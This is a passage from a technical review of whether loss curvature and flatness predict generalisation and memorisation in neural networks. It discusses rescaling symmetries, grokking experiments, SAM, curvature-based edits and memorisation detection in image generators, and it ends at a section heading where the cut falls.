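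A sharp minimum can therefore generalise exactly as well as a flat one. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region doesn't solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite for every minimum unless one layer's weights are all zero. This is because the region extends along the endless curve of equivalent solutions. But they accept that, among the minima that training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter.

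Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, but it can flatten it only up to a limit, which in the two-weight example is a top eigenvalue of 2. One fix is to score each network by the sharpness of its flattest equivalent. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) does this for a different redundancy, in which adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Another fix, in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), is to measure distance with the Fisher matrix, so that a step counts as large only if it changes the predictions a lot. Fisher-based measures may not distinguish well between networks that fit almost perfectly, because the Fisher and the Hessian are almost equal there.

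### What rescaling does to the curvature edit

The curvature edit ranks components by curvature mass, λμ, where λ comes from the gradient matrix G and μ from the activation matrix A. Suppose someone multiplies a whole ReLU layer by c and divides the next layer by c. The first layer's inputs don't change, so A and every μ stay the same. Its outputs become c times as large, but the next layer's weights are c times smaller, so every gradient g with respect to those outputs becomes g/c. G = E[ggᵀ] then becomes G/c², with the same eigenvectors.

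Every curvature mass in the layer falls by the same factor, so the ranking and each component's share of the total don't change. The edit therefore keeps the same components, and the original and rescaled networks still compute the same function as each other after the edit. In the next layer all the masses rise by a factor of c², so the ranking there doesn't change either. A ranking that pools several layers, as in the block-diagonal analysis by Bernstein and colleagues, could change.

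*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes how each neuron can instead be scaled by its own factor. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by its factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged. The earlier 2 × 2 example had λ = (4, 1) and μ = (9, 1). If each gradient direction belongs to one neuron, multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 4 divides its λ by 16, from 4 to 0.25.

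| Component | Neuron | Curvature mass before | Curvature mass after |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | First | 36 | 2.25 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | Second | 9 | 9 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | First | 4 | 0.25 |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | Second | 1 | 1 |

Before the rescaling, an edit that keeps 60% of the curvature mass keeps only u₁v₁ᵀ, which has 72% of the total. After the rescaling, the same edit keeps only u₂v₁ᵀ, which now has 72%. The original and rescaled networks compute the same function before the edit, but the edit removes the second neuron from the original network and the first from the rescaled one. If the gradient directions mix several neurons, rescaling changes the directions too.

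This kind of rescaling is possible in one of the OLMo-2 matrices that Merullo and colleagues edited. Doubling one neuron's weights in the up projection and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, because the gate only multiplies the up projection's output. So the result of the edit depends partly on how training happened to scale the neurons, a weakness it shares with SVD truncation.

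Weight decay probably limits the problem, because among equivalent networks it favours those whose incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size. This might be one reason stronger weight decay gave a clearer separation in the vision transformer, although that is only a guess. Rescaling OLMo-2's neurons at random before the edit would show how much the problem matters.

### Flat networks that only memorise

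Rescaling shows that a network can generalise without being flat. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that a network can also be as flat as possible without generalising. In their task, the input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

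Whether the flattest solutions generalise can depend on a small detail of the architecture. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), all the flattest solutions generalise if there are enough training examples. With bias terms, one of the flattest solutions only memorises the training data, using one neuron per example and outputting 0 for every input outside the training set. Another equally flat solution is correct on every input and uses only four neurons, one for each combination of the first two numbers in the input.

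With d = 30 and 100 training examples, the eigenvalues add up to about 22.3 in both networks, so in this example their sum doesn't distinguish memorisation from generalisation, but the individual eigenvalues do. If the examples are spread evenly over the four combinations, the output layer of the four-neuron network has four directions with a curvature of about 2.8 each, while that of the memorising network has 100 directions with about 0.11 each. The total for the layer is about 11.1 in both. The averaging argument predicts this, since 25 examples share each direction in the four-neuron network and every example has its own in the memorising network.

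Wen and colleagues also ran SAM on this task with 100 examples. The networks generalised perfectly when they had no bias terms. When bias terms were included, SAM found flatter solutions than ordinary training with weight decay did, but they generalised much worse. They then added a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. Some of the flattest solutions in this architecture still only memorise, yet SAM found ones that generalised almost perfectly, so its success there must depend on something besides low sharpness.

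### Networks trained on more data can be sharper

Wen and colleagues constructed their memorising network by hand, but Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found exceptions among networks trained in the ordinary way. They measured basin volume, the amount of weight space around a solution in which the training loss stays below a threshold, usually 0.1. They moved from the trained weights in a random direction until the loss crossed the threshold, and recorded the distance r. In a network with n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, which they estimated from 500 directions. They scaled the steps to the size of the weights in each layer or filter to reduce the rescaling problem.

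One experiment supported the flat-minimum hypothesis. Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training data, then measured basin volume using only the original, correctly labelled images. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks that had fitted wrong labels nearly always had smaller basins, even when the extra images were only about 3% of the original set.

Varying the amount of correct data gave the opposite result. Networks trained on 60 MNIST digits classified 67.5% of test digits correctly, compared with 97.7% for networks trained on all 60,000. But the networks trained on 60 digits had larger basins when Fan and colleagues measured the loss on those same 60 digits for both groups. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

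They also trained networks on modular arithmetic, where the answers are remainders after division by 97. Extending training from 500 to 5,000 epochs barely changed the training loss, but the volume shrank steadily and test accuracy eventually rose steeply. In this example of grokking, the solution that generalises is the sharper one.

When the dataset stayed the same, the usual pattern returned, and SAM and smaller batches both gave larger basins and better test accuracy. Adding data probably shrinks basins because each extra example constrains the weights, whether its label is right or wrong, so a large basin may mean only that the network had few examples to fit.

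### How far to trust the volumes

The volume estimates are extremely sensitive to distance. Fan and colleagues' main MNIST network has about n = 235,000 weights, so increasing r by 1% multiplies rⁿ by about 10¹⁰¹⁶. The largest of the 500 distances therefore determines almost the whole estimate, and sampling more directions nearly always increases it. The method also misses any part of the basin that a straight line from the solution cannot reach without leaving the basin.

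For these reasons, Fan and colleagues compare only the relative sizes of basins. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the order was the same with 50 directions and with a lower loss threshold. The average distance gave the same order as the largest, so a few directions with unusually large distances can't explain the result. The order was less reliable on a simple task of classifying points on a spiral, where changing the threshold could reverse it.

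Random directions can also miss sharpness that is confined to a few directions, because in a space with so many dimensions, nearly every random direction has a curvature close to the average eigenvalue. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their large-batch solutions rose steeply along only a small fraction of the dimensions, perhaps 5%.

The comparison between small and large datasets may also be slightly unfair. A network trained on only 60 digits probably reached a lower training loss than one trained on 60,000, so it would start further below the threshold. This objection applies less to the modular-arithmetic result, because the training loss hardly changed while the basin shrank.

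### Sharpness can change with the data alone

Differences in sharpness between datasets need not have anything to do with memorisation. Singh and colleagues derived the top eigenvalue for linear networks that classify data with squared error. They assumed that the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance s², and that all the layers have the same non-zero singular values. For a perfect fit with D layers, the top eigenvalue is

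D · (s²)^(1/D) · p^(1 − 1/D)

where p is the largest class's share of the data. With two layers and s² = 1, ten equal classes give 2√0.1, or 0.63. If one class makes up half the data, the value is 2√0.5, or 1.41. The second network is more than twice as sharp, although both fit their data perfectly.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, sharpness still rose with the largest class's share under a standard random initialisation, and the pattern was similar in a non-linear network. The pattern did not hold for raw inputs, whose features are correlated and vary by different amounts, so the formula is not a general correction for class balance. It does show that a difference in sharpness between two datasets can be misleading.

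### Does the shape of the spectrum work better?

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that the unevenness of the spectrum matters more than its size. If pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the total for a layer, then

Rényi sharpness = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (α − 1)

where α is a positive number other than 1 that sets how much weight the largest eigenvalues receive. At α = 0.5, eigenvalues of 100 and 1 give a sharpness of −0.18, while two equal eigenvalues give −0.69, which counts as flatter. Two eigenvalues of 1,000 give the same −0.69 as two eigenvalues of 1. Only the shares matter, so rescaling a whole layer has no effect, but rescaling single neurons still can.

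Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets and vision transformers with different learning rates, optimisers and amounts of weight decay. Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test loss than the other measures they tried, including the sum of the eigenvalues and the sharpness that SAM minimises. But they plotted the results for whichever α gave the highest correlation, which favours their measure. Their rule for choosing α from the shape of the spectrum agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases.

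A 56-layer ResNet trained with an approximation of Rényi sharpness as a penalty reached 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.9% for SAM and 72.6% for ordinary training.

Treating an even spectrum as a good sign conflicts with the averaging argument, which links many flat directions to memorisation. In the output layers of Wen and colleagues' two networks, Rényi sharpness is −log 100 (about −4.6) for the network that memorises and −log 4 (about −1.4) for the one that generalises, so the memorising network is much flatter by this measure.

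Bathula and Joshi found something similar in trained networks. Their effective rank, which is based on the same entropy in the limit as α approaches 1, rose with the share of wrong labels. However, they measured a different matrix partway through training, so both findings could be right.

### The best reply from defenders of flatness

Defenders of flatness can reply that the counterexamples are artificial. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) accepts that sharp minima can generalise in theory, but argues that sharpness and test error are strongly correlated in practice. It cites a 2019 comparison of more than 40 measures, in which sharpness measures best predicted generalisation. Fan and colleagues found exceptions in ordinary training, but these involved different datasets or much longer training. The reply is therefore strongest for networks that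 differ only in training method.

There is also a theoretical case that takes the rescaling objection into account. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all rescaled versions of a network as a single point and measures the curvature there. For a perfect fit with squared error, and under some technical conditions, the average squared slope of the output with respect to the input is at most

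(ΛC/m)² × flatness

Here "flatness" is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a smaller number means a flatter solution. Λ is the size of the first layer's weights, m is the length of the shortest training input, and C is a constant that links the two kinds of slope. A network whose output changes slowly with its input should then do well on new inputs, provided they are close to training examples. Miyagawa also proves that training can be stable near a solution only if the solution's flatness is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. Smaller batches therefore require flatter solutions, which fits what Keskar and colleagues saw.

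Wen and colleagues' memorising network doesn't contradict this theory, because 100 training examples can't be close to most of the billion or so possible inputs. But this also shows how much the theory depends on training data near every new input. Because of the factor Λ, two equally flat networks can also have very different guarantees.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested mostly transformers, using sharpness measures that rescaling does not affect, and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper minima did better on data from a different distribution. Language models are also transformers, but much of the evidence that flatter minima generalise better comes from small image classifiers.

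## Does curvature tell a memorising network from a generalising one in grokking?

Single-number measures of curvature do not reliably tell a memorising network from a generalising one. In several experiments, the loss was far flatter around networks that only memorised than around networks that generalised. The shape of the whole curvature spectrum looks more promising, but the clearest evidence for it so far is a calculation for two small networks with hand-picked weights.

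The standard task for studying grokking is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, often 97. For example, 60 + 50 = 110, which leaves 13. With 97, there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 60 comes after 59. When trained on some of these sums, the network soon gets every training sum right but does badly on the rest. Much later, sometimes after hundreds of thousands of further updates, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbs to nearly 100%.

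Grokking is a better-controlled test of curvature than most comparisons between networks, because the architecture and training data are the same, and the training loss is close to zero, both before and after the jump in test accuracy. A change in curvature can't come from a different dataset, whereas it could when Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on 60 digits and on 60,000. But the size of the weights and the network's confidence do change, and both affect curvature.

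Researchers still disagree about what ends the delay. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes theories based on the size of the weights, on competition between memorising and generalising circuits, and on an analogy with glass, which settles very slowly after fast cooling. It also cites a finding that generalising solutions fill a much larger volume of weight space than memorising ones. This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues, who found that the basin around a network shrank as it grokked. Both findings could be right if there are many more generalising solutions, each in a smaller basin.

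### The case that flatness is necessary

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, argue that a network probably has to reach a flat solution before it can generalise. They use a measure called relative flatness, which, despite its name, is higher for sharper solutions. For a classifier's last layer, they compute it as

‖W‖² × average of (1 − Σ p²) ‖φ‖²

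where W is the layer's weight matrix, φ is the representation that the layer receives, and the sum runs over the probabilities p that the network gives to each class. Doubling φ and halving W leaves the measure unchanged, so it avoids one of the rescaling problems of ordinary sharpness.

Their first piece of evidence is timing. They trained two-layer transformers on half of a modular-addition table for a million steps, with three random seeds. Relative flatness stayed high while the networks memorised and dropped sharply at about the time they began to generalise. Another candidate, neural collapse, in which the representations of each class gather around a single point, began earlier, during memorisation.

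The second piece of evidence is an intervention by Han and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded sharpness. On CIFAR-10, an image classifier reached about 60% validation accuracy with the term and 78% without it, although it fitted nearly all the training images either way. When they removed the term at epoch 200, accuracy rose to about 78% and relative flatness fell from 2,210 to 1.9. A vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes reached 38% with the term and 43% without it. A similar intervention against neural collapse did not reduce accuracy.

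The intervention shows that the sharpness term lowers accuracy, but not that sharpness itself is the cause. A network can raise this measure by enlarging its last-layer weights or making less confident predictions, and either change might lower accuracy independently of sharpness. The recovery on CIFAR-10 is also hard to interpret, because Han and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and added weight decay when they removed the term. Even the sharp classifier generalised to a large extent, since its 60% accuracy is far above the 10% expected from guessing.

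Relative flatness also depends heavily on the network's confidence. Suppose a two-class network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. Doubling its last-layer weights raises that probability to 0.988 without changing the predicted class. The factor 1 − Σp² falls from 0.18 to 0.024 while ‖W‖² quadruples, so the measure drops by almost half. Tripling the weights cuts it by 86%. Han and colleagues' proof that neural collapse leads to flatness relies on this effect. The representations stay fixed, and relative flatness goes to zero because the last-layer weights keep growing.

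### Flat networks that never generalise

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested whether flatness is enough to cause grokking. The experiment trained transformers with one or two layers on addition modulo 97 and modulo 113, using 30% of the number pairs. There were four training conditions:

- no regularisation;
- weight decay;
- SAM, the training method that seeks flat minima;
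- SAM with weight decay.

Each setting had five seeds, and the SAM conditions used radii from 0.01 to 1.25. A run counted as generalising once its accuracy passed 99% on both training and unseen sums.

None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, nor did the 20 without regularisation. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised. The table gives averages for the one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. The eigenvalues come from three of the five seeds.

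| Training | Runs that generalised | Final accuracy on unseen sums | Top Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | 25.9% | 0.0017 | 26.8 |
| SAM, radius 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 34.0% | 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.16 | 15.2 |
| SAM, radius 1, with weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.73 | 741 |

Both groups of generalising networks were sharper than both groups of memorising ones, as measured by the top eigenvalue. The network trained with SAM and weight decay was about 75,000 times as sharp as the one trained with SAM alone. Relative flatness was no better a guide to generalisation. It was slightly lower with weight decay than without regularisation, as Han and colleagues would expect. But it was lowest for SAM alone, which never generalised, and highest for the networks that generalised soonest.

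The failure of SAM alone shows that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation. Han and colleagues never claimed it was, and they also require the representations learned from the training data to be representative of new data. The sharp networks that generalised challenge their view more directly, because if flatness were necessary, networks with perfect accuracy should be flat. Harwani does not call this a contradiction, because relative flatness can change so much with confidence.

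The same objection applies to the top eigenvalue, since training on the log-loss makes a network more confident, which shrinks the curvature. Weight decay limits this confidence by keeping the weights small, which may explain why even the networks trained without regularisation were flatter than those trained with weight decay. A fairer comparison would match memorising and generalising networks on training loss or average confidence before measuring their curvature.

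The memorising networks had done more than memorise, since they got at least a quarter of the unseen sums right, whereas guessing would get about 1%. SAM alone raised the average accuracy on unseen sums somewhat in one-layer networks, to 45% at best, but the results varied a lot between seeds. Some of these runs might have generalised with much longer training.

### Why does SAM speed up grokking?

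Adding SAM to weight decay usually made grokking happen sooner. In the one-layer network on addition modulo 97, grokking took 11,169 epochs on average with weight decay alone and 2,798 with the best SAM setting. The median speed-up across seeds was 4.0 times. In two-layer networks, the best speed-up was 2.0 times for addition modulo 113 and 1.6 times for modulo 97, and one setting was slightly slower than weight decay alone. SAM computes two gradients per update, so a fourfold speed-up in epochs roughly halves the computation, and a 1.6-fold speed-up saves none.

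Harwani attributes the speed-up to flatness, but the one-layer networks trained with both SAM and weight decay mostly ended up *sharper* than those trained with weight decay alone. Chan and colleagues shortened the delay by randomly swapping about 1% of the weights within each layer, and also by adding large random noise, though neither method aims at flat solutions. SAM also moves the weights before computing each gradient, so part of its benefit might instead come from disturbing a network that has become stuck.

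### Equal traces, different spectra

Like Wen and colleagues, Harwani constructs a memorising network and a generalising one with the same Hessian trace (the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues). The task, also from Wen and colleagues, is to multiply the first two of d inputs, each +1 or −1. Both networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and the loss is half the mean squared error.

The memorising network has one neuron per training example. The neuron for example xᵢ, with answer yᵢ, has input weights r·xᵢ, a bias of −r(d − 1) and an output weight of yᵢ/r, where r > 0 sets the scale. When the input is xᵢ, the weighted sum is rd. Adding the bias leaves r, which the output weight turns into yᵢ. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one place, which lowers the weighted sum to r(d − 2) or less. Adding the bias then gives −r or less, which the ReLU turns into zero. The network is therefore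 right on every training example and outputs zero on every other input.

The generalising network has one neuron for each combination of values of the first C inputs (four when C = 2) and gives the correct output for every possible input.

In both networks, each training example activates exactly one neuron. The slope of the output is r with respect to that neuron's output weight, and 1/r in size with respect to its bias and each of its d input weights. The squares of these slopes add up to

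r² + (d + 1)/r²

for every example. For squared error at a perfect fit, the Hessian's trace is the average of this quantity over the examples, so it is the same for both networks.

Harwani gives only one curvature figure for the generalising network, the trace, but the construction determines the rest of the network's spectrum. The following figures do not appear in the paper. They are calculated from the construction, assuming 20 inputs, C = 2, r = 1 and 1,000 training examples spread evenly over the four combinations.

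In the memorising network, no two examples share a neuron, so their gradients are at right angles. Each example contributes its own eigenvalue of 22/1,000 = 0.022.

In the generalising network, 250 examples share each neuron. The slopes for the neuron's output weight, its bias and its first two input weights are the same for all 250. These four slopes form one direction with a squared length of 4. A quarter of the examples contribute to it, so its eigenvalue is 4 × ¼ = 1. The slopes for the other 18 input weights vary at random between examples, and each gives an eigenvalue of about ¼.

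| | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 | 4 |
| Non-zero eigenvalues | 1,000 of 0.022 | about 4 of 1.0 and 72 of 0.25 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | 22 | 22 |
| Effective rank | 1,000 | about 68 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 382,000 | 16 |

The generalising network's top eigenvalue is about 45 times the memorising network's, so choosing the network with the smaller top eigenvalue would select the one that memorises. The shape of the spectrum clearly separates the two, as it does for Wen and colleagues' networks. In a real sample of this size, chance would spread the eigenvalues of 0.25 between roughly 0.13 and 0.40, which would not hide the difference.

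Even in the generalising network, about four-fifths of the trace comes from the 18 inputs that have nothing to do with the answer. The weight directions tied to these inputs are fairly sharp because moving the weights along them would make the network respond to irrelevant inputs. A direction can therefore be sharp without helping to carry out the rule.

Weight size also separates the two networks, and Harwani argues that this is why weight decay leads to grokking while SAM alone does not. This may not hold in general. Harwani cites work in which a different optimiser reached generalising solutions with much larger weights, and limits the claim to the optimisers in the experiments.

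### SAM's stability window

The last part of Harwani's theorem offers an explanation for the speed-up. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle at a minimum only if the top eigenvalue is below 2/η. Under an approximation that Harwani takes from earlier work, SAM behaves as if an eigenvalue h were h(1 + γh), where γ grows with SAM's radius. A minimum can therefore be stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM. The memorising network above is an example when η = 80 and γ = 10. Its top eigenvalue is 0.022, which is below the limit of 2/80 = 0.025, but SAM raises the effective value to about 0.027, which is above the limit.

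The theorem doesn't cover the stability of the generalising network, which is also unstable under the same conditions. Its top eigenvalue is 1, far above 0.025, so even ordinary gradient descent would leave it. At the same r, the generalising network's top eigenvalue is always at least as high as the memorising network's, because sharing a neuron can only add to the curvature that one example produces by itself. Any setting that makes SAM leave the memorising solution will therefore make it leave the generalising one too.

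The explanation could still work if the two networks had different scales. Weight decay favours the r that minimises the sum of squared weights. This is about 0.23 for the memorising network, which gives a top eigenvalue of 0.41, and about 0.76 for the generalising network, which gives 1.44. The generalising solution is therefore still sharper with 1,000 examples. But the memorising network's eigenvalues are inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the order reverses below about 280 examples, and SAM could then exclude only the memorising solution. The theorem therefore supports Harwani's account only for small training sets.

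### A dimension based on the whole spectrum

If the shape of the spectrum matters, a measure that uses all the eigenvalues should do better than the trace or the largest eigenvalue. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure, the sharpness dimension, in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*. During training, the largest eigenvalue often stays near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The weights then keep moving around a bounded region instead of settling at a point, and the sharpness dimension estimates how many dimensions that region has.

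A step of gradient descent multiplies the size of a small displacement along an eigenvector of the Hessian by |1 − ηh|, where η is the learning rate and h is the eigenvalue. With η = 0.1 and eigenvalues of 25, 12, 5 and 1, the factors are 1.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their logarithms, from largest to smallest, are 0.41, −0.11, −0.69 and −1.61. The first two sum to 0.30, and adding the third would make the total negative. The sharpness dimension is 2 plus the fraction of the third term that would bring the total to zero, 0.30/0.69, or about 2.43.

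A perfectly flat direction has a factor of 1 and a logarithm of 0, so adding such a direction to this example would raise the dimension by 1. If at least one direction expands, flat directions count as extra complexity, which is the opposite of what the flat-minimum hypothesis suggests. Tuci and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training and test loss, with a main term that grows with the square root of the sharpness dimension divided by the number of examples.

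One test of the measure used small networks that grokked addition modulo 97, with 100 checkpoints from each run. The measure correlated with the generalisation gap about as well as or better than the trace and the top eigenvalue, which did worse in one of the configurations. But the comparison was made after the fact, and the spectrum changed at the same time as accuracy, not before it. Almost any quantity that shifts once during the jump in accuracy will correlate with the gap across a run's checkpoints.

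Tuci and colleagues also tried the measure on a harder case, GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained from scratch with many different settings. With the widely used optimiser AdamW, a higher top eigenvalue went with a *smaller* gap between training and test loss. Across three optimisers, the smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap. These results again came from comparing finished models and didn't test whether the gap could be forecast.

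### The local learning coefficient

Another approach is to measure how quickly the region of low loss shrinks as the limit on the loss gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where λ is the local learning coefficient. This coefficient is the complexity term in the trade-off that Carroll and colleagues used to explain memorised regression tasks.

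With a single weight and the loss w², the loss is below ε over a width of 2√ε, so λ = ½. With the loss 100w², the region is a tenth as wide but shrinks at the same rate as ε falls, so λ is still ½ even though the Hessian is 100 times as large. With the loss w⁴, λ is ¼, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The coefficient therefore roughly counts the directions that affect the loss, however steep they are, and rescaling the neurons does not change it.

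In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) argue that the memorising solution has the higher coefficient. They trained networks with quadratic activations on addition modulo 53, using 100 seeds. The estimated coefficient rose to a peak while the networks were memorising, then fell as accuracy on unseen sums rose. The Hessian trace followed nearly the same path until the networks had generalised. After that, the coefficient kept falling but the trace began to rise, even though the networks continued to generalise perfectly.

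Cullen and colleagues' theory supports this ordering less clearly than their measurements do. For numbers modulo p and a network with K hidden neurons, their formulas put the memorising solution's coefficient at no more than pK/2 and the generalising solution's at K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, the reverse of the measured order. They point out that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct neurons, and the order would be right if the generalising solution used fewer than about 344 of the 1,024. The formulas also count different things, because the one for memorisation treats the first layer as frozen.

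Changing the settings of the sampling method altered the estimated coefficient by orders of magnitude, so only estimates made with identical settings are comparable. Cullen and colleagues tracked the coefficient during training using only the training data, as a useful predictor would need to do, but they did not develop a rule for forecasting whether or when a network would generalise.

### An early warning before the jump

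Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, comes closest to testing curvature as a predictor. The measure, called the commutator defect, compares two updates made in different orders. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, and another copy takes them in the reverse order. The defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the product of the lengths of the two steps. For small steps it is approximately

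‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

where g and H are each batch's gradient and Hessian. If the loss had no curvature, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero.

In earlier work on modular arithmetic, Xu set the alarm to go off when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its starting level. This happened 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. Xu then applied the same rule to two new tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (SCAN) and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm came before generalisation in all 11 SCAN runs that had a detectable alarm and generalised, and in all 15 bracket runs that generalised. One further SCAN run generalised without a usable warning.

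These counts leave out runs that never generalise, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. The alarm is also a poor guide to when a network will generalise. In the slowest runs, it went off only 3–10% of the way to the jump. Xu reports that the lead time in SCAN closely follows 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the number of steps before generalisation. But the lead time is t minus the time of the alarm, so the two must be closely related when the alarm comes early. The formula also fails when t exceeds about 39,000, because it then puts the alarm before the start of training. The slowest SCAN runs took about 115,000 steps.

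The defect can rise even if curvature does not. If both gradients shrink to a tenth of their size and the Hessians stay the same, the defect grows tenfold. Gradients do shrink once a network has memorised its training data, but with log-loss the Hessian tends to shrink too, which would partly offset the effect.

Xu also changed training to amplify the defect, which made grokking about 32% faster on SCAN and 50% faster on the bracket task but had no effect on modular arithmetic. Suppressing the part of the gradient that points away from the network's main path through weight space delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. This suggests that movement off the main path is necessary, but the intervention removes much of the training signal along with any effect of curvature.

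## How well does curvature work as a test or tool in practice?

So far, curvature has been more useful for changing networks than for testing them. Researchers can use it to add thousands of facts to a language model with little harm to its other abilities, and models trained to have flatter loss forget less when they learn something new. But no one appears to have shown that curvature can reveal whether a language model memorised a particular answer.

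### Testing a single answer

A test of whether a model had memorised a particular answer would need a score, such as how strongly the answer activates the flat directions compared with the sharp ones, and a threshold above which the answer counts as memorised. The testers would then have to measure how often the test misses memorised answers and how often it flags answers the model worked out, using answers they had not used to choose the threshold.

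Researchers would also have to control for how common the text is, since unusual text might activate flat directions even if the model had not memorised it. A fair comparison would pair each memorised passage with one of the same kind that the model cannot recite. A different model, trained on neither passage, should predict both equally well. If the scores still differed within the pairs, rarity would be a much less likely explanation.

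The evidence from language models consists of group averages, such as the responses to memorised and clean text that Merullo and colleagues compared. How well a difference in averages identifies a single memorised passage depends on how much passages vary within each group. If the scores followed bell curves whose averages were half a standard deviation apart, a random memorised passage would outscore a random clean one only 64% of the time, compared with 92% if the averages were two standard deviations apart. The recitation rates after the curvature edit don't show how well curvature identifies individual passages, because they measure the edit's effect on the model.

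Even a fairly accurate test would mostly raise false alarms if memorised answers were rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are memorised, and that a test catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the others. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 80 of the 100 memorised ones and 990 of the remaining 9,900. Only 80 of the 1,070 flags, about 7.5%, would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

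The same test would be much more useful where memorisation is common. If 30% of a model's answers to an exam were memorised, perhaps because the questions had leaked into its training data, about 77% of the answers the test flagged would be memorised. Even in the 1% case, the test could narrow a search, since only 20 of the 8,930 answers it did not flag would be memorised.

### A warning sign in image generators

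It seems easier to detect that a model as a whole has started to memorise. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, from October 2026, tested this by tracking image generators during training. It measured how the loss curves as the image changes, with the weights held fixed.

Researchers usually measure copying by generating many images and comparing them with the training set. In this study, a generated image counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Generating 10,000 images in 100 steps each takes a million passes through the network. Testing curvature at 1,024 training images and 1,024 unseen ones, with 32 random draws for each, takes about 65,500 measurements. Each measurement takes more computation than a single pass because it involves second derivatives, but the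 method doesn't require generating any images.

Average curvature at training images rose with the share of copies, but it started rising before the copying did, so it could not show when copying began. Curvature at validation images was more informative. In generators trained on ImageNet photographs, it fell to a minimum and then rose once a model was copying heavily. The loss on validation images kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have seen no reason to stop training.

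The study also proposes stopping when the gap between the two curvatures, as a share of the training curvature, becomes large enough. On ImageNet this gap peaked at around step 100,000, which was too late for most of the models:

| Training images | Step at which lasting copying began | Share of copies later in training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,000 | 99.8% at step 150,000 |
| 256 | 5,000 | 95.5% at step 200,000 |
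| 512 | 7,000 | 85.0% at step 2,000,000 |
| 1,024 | 20,000 | 19.9% at step 2,000,000 |
| 2,048 | 100,000 | 0.57% at its peak |
| 4,096 | Never | 0.03% at one checkpoint |

These figures, from the paper's appendix, contradict the main text, where every model except the one trained on 4,096 images reached 100% within about a million steps. Either way, the researchers accept that the peak comes when memorisation is already high. The timing was better in generators trained on small pictures of faces, where the two curvatures separated at about the step when copying began to accelerate. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap passes a threshold instead of waiting for the peak, but would first have to find a threshold that works across datasets.

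Curvature was much less informative about individual images. In the face generators, the curvature at an image did not predict how often the model reproduced it. On ImageNet, the images that a model copied generally had higher average curvature than those it did not, but again this difference between groups could not be used to test single images.

The researchers had more success when they measured curvature in a model that had not been trained on the images. They removed the ten most-copied images from the training set, trained a second model, and compared the two models' losses on those ten. Curvature in the second model roughly followed the difference in loss for most of training, but not at the end, when the difference kept growing and the trend in curvature reversed. The test is also impractical for checking many images because it requires retraining the model.

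### Which texts survive removal?

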